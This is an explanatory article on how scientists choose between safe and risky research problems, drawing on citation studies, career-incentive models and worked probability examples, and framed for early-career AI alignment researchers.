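# Why Scientists Choose Safe, Tractable Problems, and What This Means for New AI Alignment Researchers

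## How scientists come to work on the problems they do

Problem choice is a scientist's decision to spend months or years on one research question rather than others. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied it for decades, largely because a field can only discover what its members decide to attempt. Some questions will almost certainly yield a publishable paper, while others may lead nowhere but would matter more if answered. Many scientists, and many people who study science, complain that researchers now take too few risks.

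Judging that complaint requires distinguishing what scientists prefer, what employers and funders reward, and what scientists actually do. A biologist who prefers risky problems may still spend years on routine work because her contract is short, and her publication list will look much like that of a colleague who never wanted to do anything else.

### The choice

Suppose a researcher can spend the next two years on either of two projects. The routine project has an 80% chance of working and would be worth 20 points of scientific value. The long shot has a 20% chance and would be worth 80 points. Multiplying chance by value gives an average of 16 points for both, but the long shot's results vary more, with a standard deviation of 32 points compared with 8 for the routine project. Economists call researchers risk-averse if they choose the routine project and would still choose it if the long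 shot's average were somewhat higher than 16. Whether that choice is a mistake depends on something the arithmetic leaves out, which is what happens to a researcher who has nothing to show after two years.

The two years are spent either way. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) compares such spending to the price of a lottery ticket, since the researcher has to put in the time to find out how the project ends. It adds that failed research rarely leaves science as a whole worse off, because most of it leaves a field roughly where it was. But a researcher has time for only so many of these projects, and someone on a two-year contract may have time for only one.

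Scientists' choices also depend on the journal referees, hiring committees and grant panels who decide how much a finding counts. Their valuation can differ from the researcher's own and from the finding's worth to the world. They mostly see results, whereas risk depends on the researcher's earlier choice of project. Azoulay and Greenblatt, in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, define scientific risk taking as committing effort to a project whose range of possible outcomes is wider, less well understood or less well charted than those of the available alternatives. By this definition, whether a project succeeds or fails doesn't change how risky it was to take on.

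### Safe, risky, tractable, important, novel

Writers on problem choice often let these words run together, although they pick out different things.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe problem | A problem with a high chance of yielding a publishable result, usually of modest value |
| Risky problem | A problem with a substantial chance of yielding nothing publishable, and a larger value if it succeeds |
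| Tractable problem | A problem on which one can expect available methods to make visible progress |
| Important problem | A problem whose solution would matter much to a field or to the world, whether or not anyone can solve it now |
| Novelty | How unusual a paper's ingredients or combinations are compared with earlier work |

A Cochrane review, which pools the results of many studies of one medical treatment, is one of the safest kinds of research. Franzoni and Stephan point out that a researcher who starts one is sure she can finish and publish it.

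The Human Genome Project shows that an important problem need not be risky. When it began in 1990, existing techniques were enough to guarantee eventual success, and the doubt was whether the work could be finished in the planned fifteen years; a working draft took ten. But a tractable problem can still be unsafe for a junior researcher who needs a paper of her own within three years, because a result that is certain in year ten is little help to her.

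Research can be risky without being novel. The immunologist James Allison had long studied CTLA-4, a molecule that dampens the immune response. By the mid-2000s, cancer vaccines had shown very limited efficacy, several antibody treatments had caused serious harm, and drug companies had little interest in immunotherapy. Allison continued his existing line of work. It led to a drug that was approved in the United States in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. The risk he took was to persist, and Franzoni and Stephan observe that the usual measures of novelty would not have detected it. Novel research can also be quite safe. For example, a chemist who runs a standard test on an untested compound is doing something novel and tractable with little risk, though the result may not matter to anyone.

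### Where the uncertainty lies

A project can disappoint for several unrelated reasons, which Franzoni and Stephan sort into uncertainty about outcomes, probability and value. Their example is the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, an array of light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. Neutrinos have almost no mass and pass through matter nearly undisturbed, so they carry information from distant cosmic events but are very hard to detect. In 1987, the physicist Francis Halzen and a co-author proposed using deep polar ice as the detector.

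Uncertainty about outcomes concerns what a project might find, including things nobody was looking for. Exploration has many possible results, whereas a test of one hypothesis has only two. Halzen's team discovered that it had placed its instrument in ice too shallow and too full of bubbles for the intended purpose, but then realised that it had built an extremely sensitive detector of supernovae. By contrast, the biochemist Gregory Petsko told Franzoni and Stephan that determining a protein's structure ends in complete success or complete failure, with no intermediate results to publish. Two projects with the same chance of reaching their main goal can therefore differ considerably in how safe they are.

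Uncertainty about probability is closest to what most people mean by risk, and it has four sources:

- **Epistemic:** the theory behind the method may be wrong. IceCube's plan for detecting bursts of neutrinos drew partly on recent theoretical work.
- **Technical:** details of execution remain open. The original proposal assumed clear ice at around 500 metres, an error of about a kilometre.
- **Organizational:** the team may lack the people, equipment or access it needs, which at the South Pole was no small matter.
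- **Natural:** the method may work perfectly and the phenomenon may fail to appear. Theorists are spared this one.

Even if a project succeeds, its value is uncertain. The discovery may lead to little further research. Another team may also publish it first, and a second report is worth less than the first, so a researcher choosing a problem has to guess what rival teams are doing.

In the March 2021 version of their paper, Franzoni and Stephan consider what is at stake for the scientist's own career, reputation and future funding, as well as the value to science and society. The result can be an outright loss for the scientist, though not for science. One such loss is a poor reception by peers, which can come before any experiment has failed. Halzen presented his idea at a relatively small conference in Poland partly because he worried that colleagues would think it wild. An eminent scientist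 who changed fields at 55 described to Franzoni and Stephan a fear of giving up a leading position for obscurity and struggling to attract money and collaborators, rather than a fear of finding nothing. Money and collaborators did prove hard to attract for years afterward.

Franzoni and Stephan want grant reviewers to quantify some of this. If *p* is the chance that the method works, *q* the chance that the phenomenon occurs, and *u* the value of the finding, the project's expected value is *p* × *q* × *u*. A method with a 50% chance of working, aimed at an event with a 40% chance of occurring, gives the 20% of the long shot described earlier. A likely by-product adds its own chance times its value. (Their 2022 formula also adds a term for the case in which both findings occur, and appears to count that case twice.) Stirling (2023) objected to the approach in *Against misleading technocratic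 precision in research evaluation and wider policy*. Franzoni and Stephan themselves concede that the formula treats a 20% based on a track record the same as a 20% that a reviewer has guessed, although most people prefer the known odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion.

### How papers become jobs and grants

A scientist's employer usually cannot tell how well she chose her problems or how hard she worked, but it can count her papers. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes how universities rely on such counts in hiring, mid-term review, tenure (the decision to grant a permanent post) and promotion. Committees look at how many papers a candidate has, how often other papers cite them, and the Journal Impact Factor, which measures how often a journal's recent articles are cited. A hit paper, one among the most cited in its field and year (often the top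 5%), can greatly help a career.

Grant panels consider an applicant's publication list, and the grant then pays for the staff and equipment needed to produce more papers. Success in raising money also counts towards promotion. In American medical schools, most faculty in the basic sciences hold "soft money" posts, in which a researcher must raise most of her own salary from grants. If a project fails, she can lose her job. Career pressure is the need to show results within a fixed period to get or keep a job or funding. It also exists outside science, but few other professions tie it so closely to one kind of product, which in science is the published paper.

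The evaluation window is the fixed period over which a scientist's work is judged. It may be the years before a tenure decision, the three years before an interim review or the months of a fellowship. For that decision, work that produces results only after the window closes counts the same as work that produces none.

Katalin Karikó's career is the usual example. At the University of Pennsylvania, she hoped to make medicine from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery. She submitted more than 20 grant applications and was repeatedly refused. In 1995, with no grants to support her, she moved to a non-faculty position without prospects of advancement. Her decisive paper with the immunologist Drew Weissman appeared in 2005, after several leading journals had rejected it, and did not reach 500 citations until 2015. The technique later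 made possible the first Covid-19 vaccines approved in the United States and Europe, but that success took longer than any tenure clock allows. Her story became famous because it ended well, and it doesn't show how many refused applicants were wrong. Franzoni and colleagues allow that the early refusals may have reflected a real gap, since nobody then knew how to stop the immune system from attacking synthetic RNA.

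Her case also shows how an established scientist can support risky work. Weissman paid for part of their early work together from a grant with no direct connection to messenger RNA. Panels want preliminary results before they will fund a project, and researchers commonly produce those results with money left from an earlier award, which newcomers don't have. This fits Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding, from more than 100,000 renewal cycles of the US National Institutes of Health's main research grant, that risky grants were renewed at markedly lower rates and that the penalty was larger for novice investigators.

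### Tradition against innovation

Scholars described this conflict long before anyone could measure it. Heinze and Münch (2016), in *Editors' Introduction*, quote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who saw an "internal tension" in science because professional standards must impose discipline while encouraging rebellion against it. Polanyi thought discipline had the stronger influence, because referees first ask whether a paper is plausible and valuable, and a paper can be both without surprising anyone. The sociologist Richard Whitley similarly argued that scientists must show how new work connects with what their specialist colleagues already know, because they earn their reputations by convincing those colleagues.

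The best-known phrase for the pull between tradition and innovation in science is "essential tension", from a 1959 lecture by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He was speaking at a meeting on how to identify creative scientists, where much of the discussion was about open-minded, unconventional thinkers. Kuhn replied that a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. He saw tradition as partly a route to innovation, because deep immersion in a tradition allows a scientist to notice where it breaks down. Later writers have tended to sharpen this into a conflict of incentives between steady output and risky originality. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) tested this version on millions of biomedical abstracts.

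Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) explains where the traditional problems come from. Most research is what he called normal science, work within a framework of theory, methods and model solutions that a community takes for granted. Kuhn compared the problems of normal science to puzzles, because the framework lets scientists assume that they have solutions. The framework also steers the community away from questions that lack this assurance, however pressing they are, even when nobody is worried about their job. Kuhn's own examples were a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, which may not be puzzles because they may have no solution.

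In a 1975 essay, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described science as a competition for authority in which a scientist's rivals judge her work and choosing a problem is a kind of investment. A newcomer can pursue what he called succession, working within the limits set by established figures for fairly predictable rewards. Or she can attempt subversion, trying to change what the field counts as good work. Subversion requires a far larger investment and brings rewards only if it succeeds, because the people she challenges control the recognition she would otherwise receive.

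Kuhn and Bourdieu both expect most science to be conventional, but they would disagree about the effect of changing scientists' terms of employment. Kuhn attributes caution to training and shared conviction, so he would expect a scientist with a secure post to go on solving puzzles. For Bourdieu, caution comes from a scientist's position in the competition, so a different position should change what she attempts. It would not necessarily make her bolder, because Bourdieu thought that those at the top have their own reasons to defend the existing order.

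### AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, or aims that are good. The field is young and overlaps with machine learning, and some of its work also draws on philosophy and mathematics. People enter it through doctoral study, mentored fellowships that often last only a few months, jobs at AI companies and non-profit institutes, or grants for independent work. An early-career alignment researcher is someone in the first years of this work.

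## What published papers show about safe and risky research

Nobody keeps a list of the projects that scientists consider and reject, so researchers who study problem choice on a large scale have to infer it from published papers. They look at what each paper adds to earlier knowledge and how much attention it later attracts. Foster and colleagues did this for biomedical chemistry, as a test of Kuhn's essential tension. They concluded that risky research brings more citations on average than safe research, but not enough to make up for its higher chance of failure. Their data support the citation advantage fairly well, but the claim that it doesn't make up for the risk depends on a failure rate that they had to assume.

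### A map of chemical knowledge

Foster and colleagues began with 6,455,756 abstracts from 1934 to 2008 in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The library tags articles with the chemicals they discuss. The researchers linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same article, creating a network that grew each year. By 2008, it contained 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links. An algorithm then divided the network into clusters of chemicals that often appear together, which correspond roughly to subfields.

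This let them sort every link in a new article by whether anyone had published it before and whether it stayed within one cluster. For example, a 2007 article showed that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells from kainic acid, a nerve poison. Both substances were in the same neurobiological cluster, but nobody had linked them in print, so Foster and colleagues called the link a new consolidation, one of the five strategies in their scheme.

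| Strategy | What the article does | Share of links, 1983–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Introduces a chemical that was not yet in the network | 1.8% |
| New consolidation | Links two known chemicals in the same cluster for the first time | 12.4%, together with new bridges |
| New bridge | Links two known chemicals in different clusters for the first time | (see above) |
| Repeat consolidation | Returns to a known link within a cluster | 85.8%, together with repeat bridges |
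| Repeat bridge | Returns to a known link between clusters | (see above) |

These are shares of links, not of articles, so articles that mention many chemicals count most. An article on ten chemicals contributes 45 links, compared with one for an article on two. Some links are also accidental, since two chemicals can appear in the same abstract without having much to do with each other. Still, known links outnumber unfamiliar ones by six to one, and these problems seem unlikely to reverse that.

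The shares barely changed between 1983 and 2008, which surprised Foster and colleagues because the opportunities had changed so much. The number of chemicals in the database grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals. For every known link, there were 22 unexplored ones in 1983 and 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were not taking full advantage of the new possibilities, even if chemists could dismiss the great majority of the untested pairs without an experiment.

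They also fitted a model in which an imaginary average scientist picks links at random, with some bias towards familiar ones. To reproduce the published record, that bias had to grow sharply over time. This largely restates the finding that the share of new links stayed stable, because if that share is constant while the pool of possible links grows, the fitted bias has to rise. The stability can also be explained by limited resources. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, but the number of experiments depends on how many scientists and laboratories there are, and no research community could grow that fast. The fitted bias can therefore rise without individual scientists becoming more timid.

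### Do the extra citations cover the extra risk?

To compare rewards, Foster and colleagues classified whole articles as well as links. A repeat project contains no new links or chemicals. A new project contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump project contains at least one new chemical. Among articles published from 1983 to 2002, repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations in the three years after publication, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90.

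Citation counts for the rarer strategies also had a higher standard deviation, which means that articles using them were more likely to receive either very few citations or very many. On average, articles using a strategy ten times rarer than another received 2.26 more citations.

Only published articles can collect citations, so a scientist choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it will produce no article at all. Its expected number of citations is the chance of publication, *p*, times the average for published projects of its type. A scientist who cares only about this figure would be indifferent between a new project and a repeat project when

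*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38

A new project does at least as well on average as a repeat project if it is at least 0.76 times as likely to succeed (8.38 / 11.00). For a jump project, the threshold is 0.65 (8.38 / 12.90).

| Project | Mean citations | Break-even success rate, relative to repeat | Break-even rate if 90% of repeat projects succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1 | 90% |
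| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 68.6% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 58.5% |

Foster and colleagues thought real projects were unlikely to meet these thresholds, which require a new project to be at most 24% less likely to succeed than a repeat project, and a jump at most 35% less likely. They therefore concluded that a scientist who wants citations does best to stay with repeat projects.

In the earlier example, the long shot had a 20% chance of working and had to be worth four times as much as the routine project to match its average. A published jump brings only about one and a half times the citations of a published repeat. If jumps, like the long shot, succeeded only a quarter as often as repeats, they would average far fewer citations per attempt. But the data don't show how often jumps succeed compared with repeats.

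### The missing failures

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe failure, because every link in their sample comes from a project that produced a publication. This affects both their claim that scientists avoid risk and their claim that taking risks isn't worthwhile.

Suppose a field starts 100 projects, and 20 of them explore something new. If 90% of the ordinary projects and 45% of the exploratory ones succeed, the field publishes 72 ordinary papers and 9 exploratory ones, so exploration makes up 11% of its literature. Exploration would also make up 11% of the literature in a field that started only 11 exploratory projects out of 100, if all its projects succeeded equally often. Scientists in the first field choose exploratory projects almost twice as often, but readers can't see that difference in the published papers.

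The two claims are also in tension, because both depend on how often risky projects fail. If they fail often, the case that they aren't worth the risk is stronger, but scientists must be attempting many more of them than they publish. If they seldom fail, their rarity in print is good evidence that scientists are cautious, but the citations may well be worth the risk. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that risky papers are probably rare both because scientists seldom choose such projects and because the projects often fail. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, a later analysis of links between compounds, genes and diseases, likewise found that scientists connect only a small share of the available facts in print. It leaves open whether they lack resources or interest, or whether many combinations give negative results.

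Scientists may not be the ones choosing safe problems. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) describes a field experiment by Boudreau and colleagues at an American medical school, in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel research proposals. If funders do the same, some risky papers are missing because the scientists who wanted to write them could not get the money.

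The break-even rates also depend on what failed projects produce and how long projects take. The calculation treats a failed project as worth nothing, but a chemist whose search for a new compound fails may still have enough data for an ordinary paper on known ones. If half of all failed projects yielded an average repeat paper, a new project would need to succeed only about 49% of the time rather than 68.6%, and a jump about 38%. If new projects took 50% longer than repeat projects, they could never break even in citations per year, because they would need a success rate above 100%, while jumps would need a rate of about 88%.

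Many articles in the risky categories may not have been risky. An article counts as a new project if it has one unfamiliar link, even if that link comes from a chemical mentioned in passing. Such projects might easily succeed 76% as often as repeat projects. That rate is much harder to reach for a project whose whole purpose is to test an untried idea, but the average of 11.00 citations includes both kinds of project.

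The study found that published work of the rarer kinds attracts more citations on average, with more variation, but it doesn't show how often scientists who attempt such work end up with nothing to publish. Finding that out would require following projects from the beginning, and Foster and colleagues suggest adding research proposals to the data.

### Prizes, and the 2015 version

Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take risks for a chance at extraordinary recognition, even if the expected citations don't justify the risk. They compiled the 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, ranging from the Nobel Prizes to an award for research on cellulose, and gathered 241,176 articles the winners had published in the 30 years before their awards. Jumps and new consolidations were more common in these articles than in the literature as a whole, as they were in the most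 highly cited articles. The difference was small in absolute terms, but substantial given how rare these links are.

This fits the idea of a gamble, but the evidence comes from scientists who won prizes. We don't know how many equally bold scientists won no prize or left research. Prize winners may also have had better laboratories, which would have made the same projects less risky for them. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier. If enough risky projects succeed, citations alone could explain why scientists attempt them.

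The study appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) reports the same database of more than 6.4 million publications and the same 137 awards. Wang and colleagues likewise summarise the journal version as finding that innovative publications receive more citations on average, with a higher standard deviation, and are more likely to be among the top 1% most cited and to win awards. The citation averages and break-even rates above come from the 2013 preprint.

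Later writers have tended to forget the assumption. *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023) cites the 2015 article for the claim that scientists rarely take up innovative research because its rewards cannot offset the loss from rejection. This hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody observed it in the MEDLINE abstracts.

### Unusual combinations

Chemistry may be a special case, and counting chemicals is only one way to recognise unusual work. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields and judged how unusual each paper was by the combinations of journals it cited. For each pair of journals, it compared how often papers cited the two together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron*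 alongside *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and alongside *Life Sciences* far less often.

They then recorded how conventional each paper's typical (median) pairing was, and whether its most unusual pairings, those at the 10th percentile, were rarer than chance. Most papers were very conventional by these measures. In the 1980s and 1990s, fewer than 4% of papers had a typical pairing rarer than chance, and even the most unusual pairings were rarer than chance in only about 41% of papers.

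The next table gives the percentage of papers in each group that became hits, defined here as the top 5% by citations over eight years. It covers papers from 1990 to 2000.

| | With unusual pairings | Without unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that were only novel did slightly worse than papers that were only conventional, and papers that were both did much better than either. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who used his new calculus to reach his laws of gravitation but presented them in accepted geometry. Teams combined the two more often than individuals did. About half of the papers with three or more authors contained unusual pairings, compared with 36% of single-author papers, and the larger teams' other references were no less conventional.

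This makes the choice between tradition and innovation look less stark than it does in the work of Kuhn's successors, because a researcher can add one unfamiliar element to an otherwise ordinary project. The table is not a guide to risk, however, because the study again covered only published papers, and a hit rate doesn't show how many papers were barely noticed. Even in the most successful group, more than 90% of papers were not hits.

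### Late recognition

Wang and colleagues looked at both the most and the least cited articles, and tracked citations for longer. They took 661,643 research articles published in 2001 and searched their references for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave more weight to a new pair if the two journals had little in common. By this stricter test, 89% of the articles had no novelty. They called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

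One of their examples is a paper by Peter Klein and colleagues on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Doctors had used the drug widely without knowing how it worked. Klein's team connected it with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps switch genes off, and discovered that the drug blocks this enzyme. The paper was the first to cite the journal *Gene Expression* alongside psychiatry journals. The discovery suggested new ways to treat bipolar disorder and led to many studies of valproic acid as a cancer drug.

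Over 15 years, highly novel papers were more likely than comparable papers without novelty to be cited either very often or very rarely. Their odds of landing in the top 10% of their field by citations, rather than in the middle 80%, were 18% higher, and their odds of landing in the bottom 10% were 15% higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, but the chance was still small. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6%.

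The advantage took time to appear. When citations were counted for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the 1% most cited. They moved ahead from the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pairing but scored below the top 1% for novelty, were significantly ahead only after nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A committee that looked at journal names and two years of citations would therefore tend to undervalue highly novel papers.

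Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. For the first seven years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited in their own field. Wang and colleagues read this as consistent with resistance from existing paradigms, though specialists may also take longer to find a use for an unfamiliar method.

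Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years. If papers on unusual chemistry gain recognition as slowly as papers that cite unusual combinations of journals, the three-year averages understate how many citations a risky paper eventually receives. Such a paper could then break even at a success rate lower than the calculated 0.76 or 0.65, provided the later citations arrive before the scientist is evaluated.

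The long-run advantage of novel papers may look larger than it is, because Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper reused it within three years. They did this to exclude trivial combinations, but the rule also excludes novel papers whose combinations nobody took up. They report checking their main results against this choice.

Other studies they review are less favourable to novel work. Fleming (2001) found that patents with unfamiliar combinations of technologies received fewer citations on average, though with more variation. A 2012 study by Azoulay and others found that papers with more unusual pairs of medical subject headings also had fewer citations. If published novel work receives fewer citations on average, choosing a novel project lowers a scientist's expected citations even when novel projects succeed as often as ordinary ones. The evidence that novel work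 has more varied results is more consistent than the evidence that it receives more citations on average.

### The cost to collective discovery

A choice that makes sense for each scientist can still be bad for the field. If twenty laboratories each pick the most reliable experiment on the same well-known molecule, each may get a paper, but together they will learn little more than five would have. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this problem by modelling scientific knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. They analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years and concluded that biomedical scientists choose experiments conservatively and could uncover the network faster by taking more risk.

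Missing failures are less of a problem for this argument, because a field can absorb failures that would end an individual career. Its weakness is that uncovering links faster isn't the same as making progress, since some repeated experiments catch errors and some untested links aren't worth knowing. Foster and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later study, accept that not everyone should pursue risky strategies and that studying a known relationship more deeply has value.

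Career incentives are the usual explanation for this crowding. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the sociologist James Evans, a co-author of both studies, suggests rewarding groups or funding investigators rather than projects, so that they can spread risk across several pieces of work. In *A crowded frontier*, Evans also attributes the crowding to how quickly new results now circulate, which leads scientists everywhere to work on the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas and methods. Job security would not address this cause, because scientists with secure jobs would still read the same results.

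### AI tools and narrower topics

Tools can draw scientists to the same problems too. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to focus on scientists who use AI rather than develop it. They used a language model to classify 310,957 of the papers as using AI, and its classifications agreed well with human experts' judgments.

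Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an estimated 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. Some of these differences probably reflect who adopts AI. In the career comparison, a scientist counts as a user after publishing an AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. The advantage in output and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

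The study measured the range of topics by placing papers in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how much of the space a random batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so later researchers were drawing on the same popular result without building much on each other's work.

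Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus. But they compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have broadened over the same decades. The share of AI papers has risen steeply, however, and a narrow range of topics among them would matter more as the tools spread. Most of the evidence comes from older methods, such as image-recognition networks, and the findings on large language models are preliminary.

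Hao and colleagues propose that the cause is the supply of data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used, but areas with plenty of data attracted a disproportionate share of AI use. AI tools make problems with abundant data more tractable, and scientists who work on those problems get more papers and citations. Problems with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, can lose researchers because progress elsewhere has become easier, even if no one is afraid of failure.

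*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI are more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt AI to the concepts of their own field. This need not contradict the evidence above, because a paper can combine ideas in an unusual way and still address a problem that many others are studying. For example, a geologist who applies a neural network to a famous earthquake catalogue may cite journals that few people have cited together, while dozens of other groups are working on the same catalogue.

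## Why career pressure can make safe problems the rational choice

A researcher who doesn't dislike risk may still choose safe problems because she wants to keep working as a scientist. Whether safe problems help her do that depends on what her employer requires, as an example with invented success rates shows.

### Three papers or one hit

Suppose a researcher can finish five projects before a committee decides whether to give her a permanent job, and the committee wants three papers. Safe projects succeed 90% of the time and risky ones 60%, each independently of the others. A successful safe project earns 8.38 citations and a successful risky one 12.90, the averages that Foster and colleagues found for repeat projects and jumps. Five safe projects then bring an expected 37.7 citations (5 × 0.9 × 8.38), and five risky ones bring 38.7 (5 × 0.6 × 12.90). If she cared only about expected citations,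 she would slightly prefer the risky projects.

Her chance of getting the job is the chance of three, four or five successes. For safe projects, this is 7.3% + 32.8% + 59.0%, or about 99%. For risky projects, it is 34.6% + 25.9% + 7.8%, or about 68%. Choosing the risky set would gain her one expected citation but raise her chance of not getting the job from about 1 in 100 to almost 1 in 3. This committee ignores the risky set's advantage in citations, and the set does badly mainly because it yields fewer papers on average (3 rather than 4.5).

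Now suppose another employer ignores the number of papers and wants one hit paper. Each safe project has a 2% chance of producing a hit, and each risky project has a 10% chance. Five safe projects would then produce at least one hit about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), and five risky projects would do so about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The same researcher, with the same attitude to risk, should now choose the risky projects.

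| Projects | Expected citations | Chance of at least three papers | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 safe | 37.7 | 99% | 10% |
| 4 safe, 1 risky | 37.9 | 98% | 17% |
| 3 safe, 2 risky | 38.1 | 94% | 24% |
| 5 risky | 38.7 | 68% | 41% |

Replacing one safe project with a risky one barely changes the researcher's chance of reaching three papers, because two of her projects can fail. The number that can fail depends on the length of the evaluation window. If she had time for eight projects, she could make all of them risky and still reach three papers 95% of the time. With time for only three, she would reach three papers 73% of the time if all were safe and 22% of the time if all were risky.

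Career pressure therefore favours safe problems as long as ordinary work is enough to meet the requirement. Fiercer competition can make ordinary work insufficient, and then the pressure favours risky problems. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play it safe. But one student recently told him that, because the academic job market was nearly unwinnable, they were "willing to gamble quite aggressively". This is only one student's account, but it shows how someone might reason when ordinary work won't get them a job.

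### Why committees don't reward bold failures

The illustration takes the committee's demands as given. Scientists sit on these committees, and many of them complain that science takes too few risks. But Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that a committee can't give credit for a bold project that failed, because it can't tell a bold failure from an idle one.

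In what economists call a hidden-action problem, an employer wants hard work but can't observe it, so must pay for results, which depend partly on luck. In Gross and Bergstrom's mathematical model, the scientific community is the employer, and the contract is its tradition of rewarding discoveries with jobs, money and prestige. A researcher's colleagues can see how hard she works, but her career depends on scientists elsewhere who see only her CV.

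Each researcher in the model carries out one study and chooses how much risk to take, *r*, and how much effort to make, *e*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With full effort, *r* is the chance that the study yields nothing publishable. In the main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and publishable results have an average value of *r*, so riskier studies fail more often but produce better papers. Multiplying the two gives the average scientific output:

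*s* = *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

If the risk *r* is 0, a hard-working researcher always publishes, but her papers are worthless. If *r* is 1, she never publishes. Output is highest at full effort and *r* = 0.5, where it is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If a researcher puts effort *e* into a study with risk *r*, the chance of failure is 1 − *e*(1 − *r*). A researcher who puts full effort into a study with a risk of one half fails 50% of the time, and so does one who puts half effort into a study with no risk. Their failures look the same on a CV. The community would like to protect the first researcher, but any reward for failure also goes to the second.

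Gross and Bergstrom then specify what researchers want. An effort of *e* lowers their utility by 0.1*e*², so each additional bit of work is more unpleasant than the last. A reward of *w* is worth √*w* to them, so a reward four times as large is worth only twice as much. A researcher would therefore rather have 0.25 for certain (worth 0.5) than an even chance of 0.5 or nothing (worth about 0.35 on average). She objects to scientific risk only when it threatens her livelihood. The community's total rewards cannot exceed the scientific value its members produce.

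If everyone could see effort and risk, the community would ask for full effort and a risk of one half, and pay 0.25 to everyone who complied, whether or not their study worked. Each researcher's payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. When effort is hidden, this fails because a researcher who does nothing still collects the 0.25 and avoids the 0.1 deducted for effort.

Paying the same amount for every publication would make researchers work, but they would choose a risk of zero and publish worthless papers. The community could instead pay each researcher what her discovery was worth, which Gross and Bergstrom call a soft-money contract. Researchers would then work at full effort but choose a risk of only one third, because a discovery four times as valuable would do them only twice as much good.

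The community in the model chooses the reward rule that leaves its members best off. This rule rewards better papers more, but it also gives something to researchers whose studies fail. Gross and Bergstrom compare it with the rule chosen by an imaginary social planner who cares about scientific output first and researchers' welfare second. They report an output of 0.203 under the community's rule, an output of 0.25 under the planner's, and a payoff of 0.4 when nothing is hidden. The other figures in the table follow from their equations.

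| Reward rule | Risk | Effort | Output | Researcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, with effort and risk visible | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Planner's rule | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Pay equal to the discovery's value | 0.33 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Community's rule | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.34 |

A researcher whose study fails receives about a tenth of the average reward under the planner's rule, compared with about a third under the community's rule. The planner's rule produces more science because it rewards failure much less and major discoveries much more. Researchers who set their own rules won't accept it because it would lower their payoff from 0.34 to 0.26.

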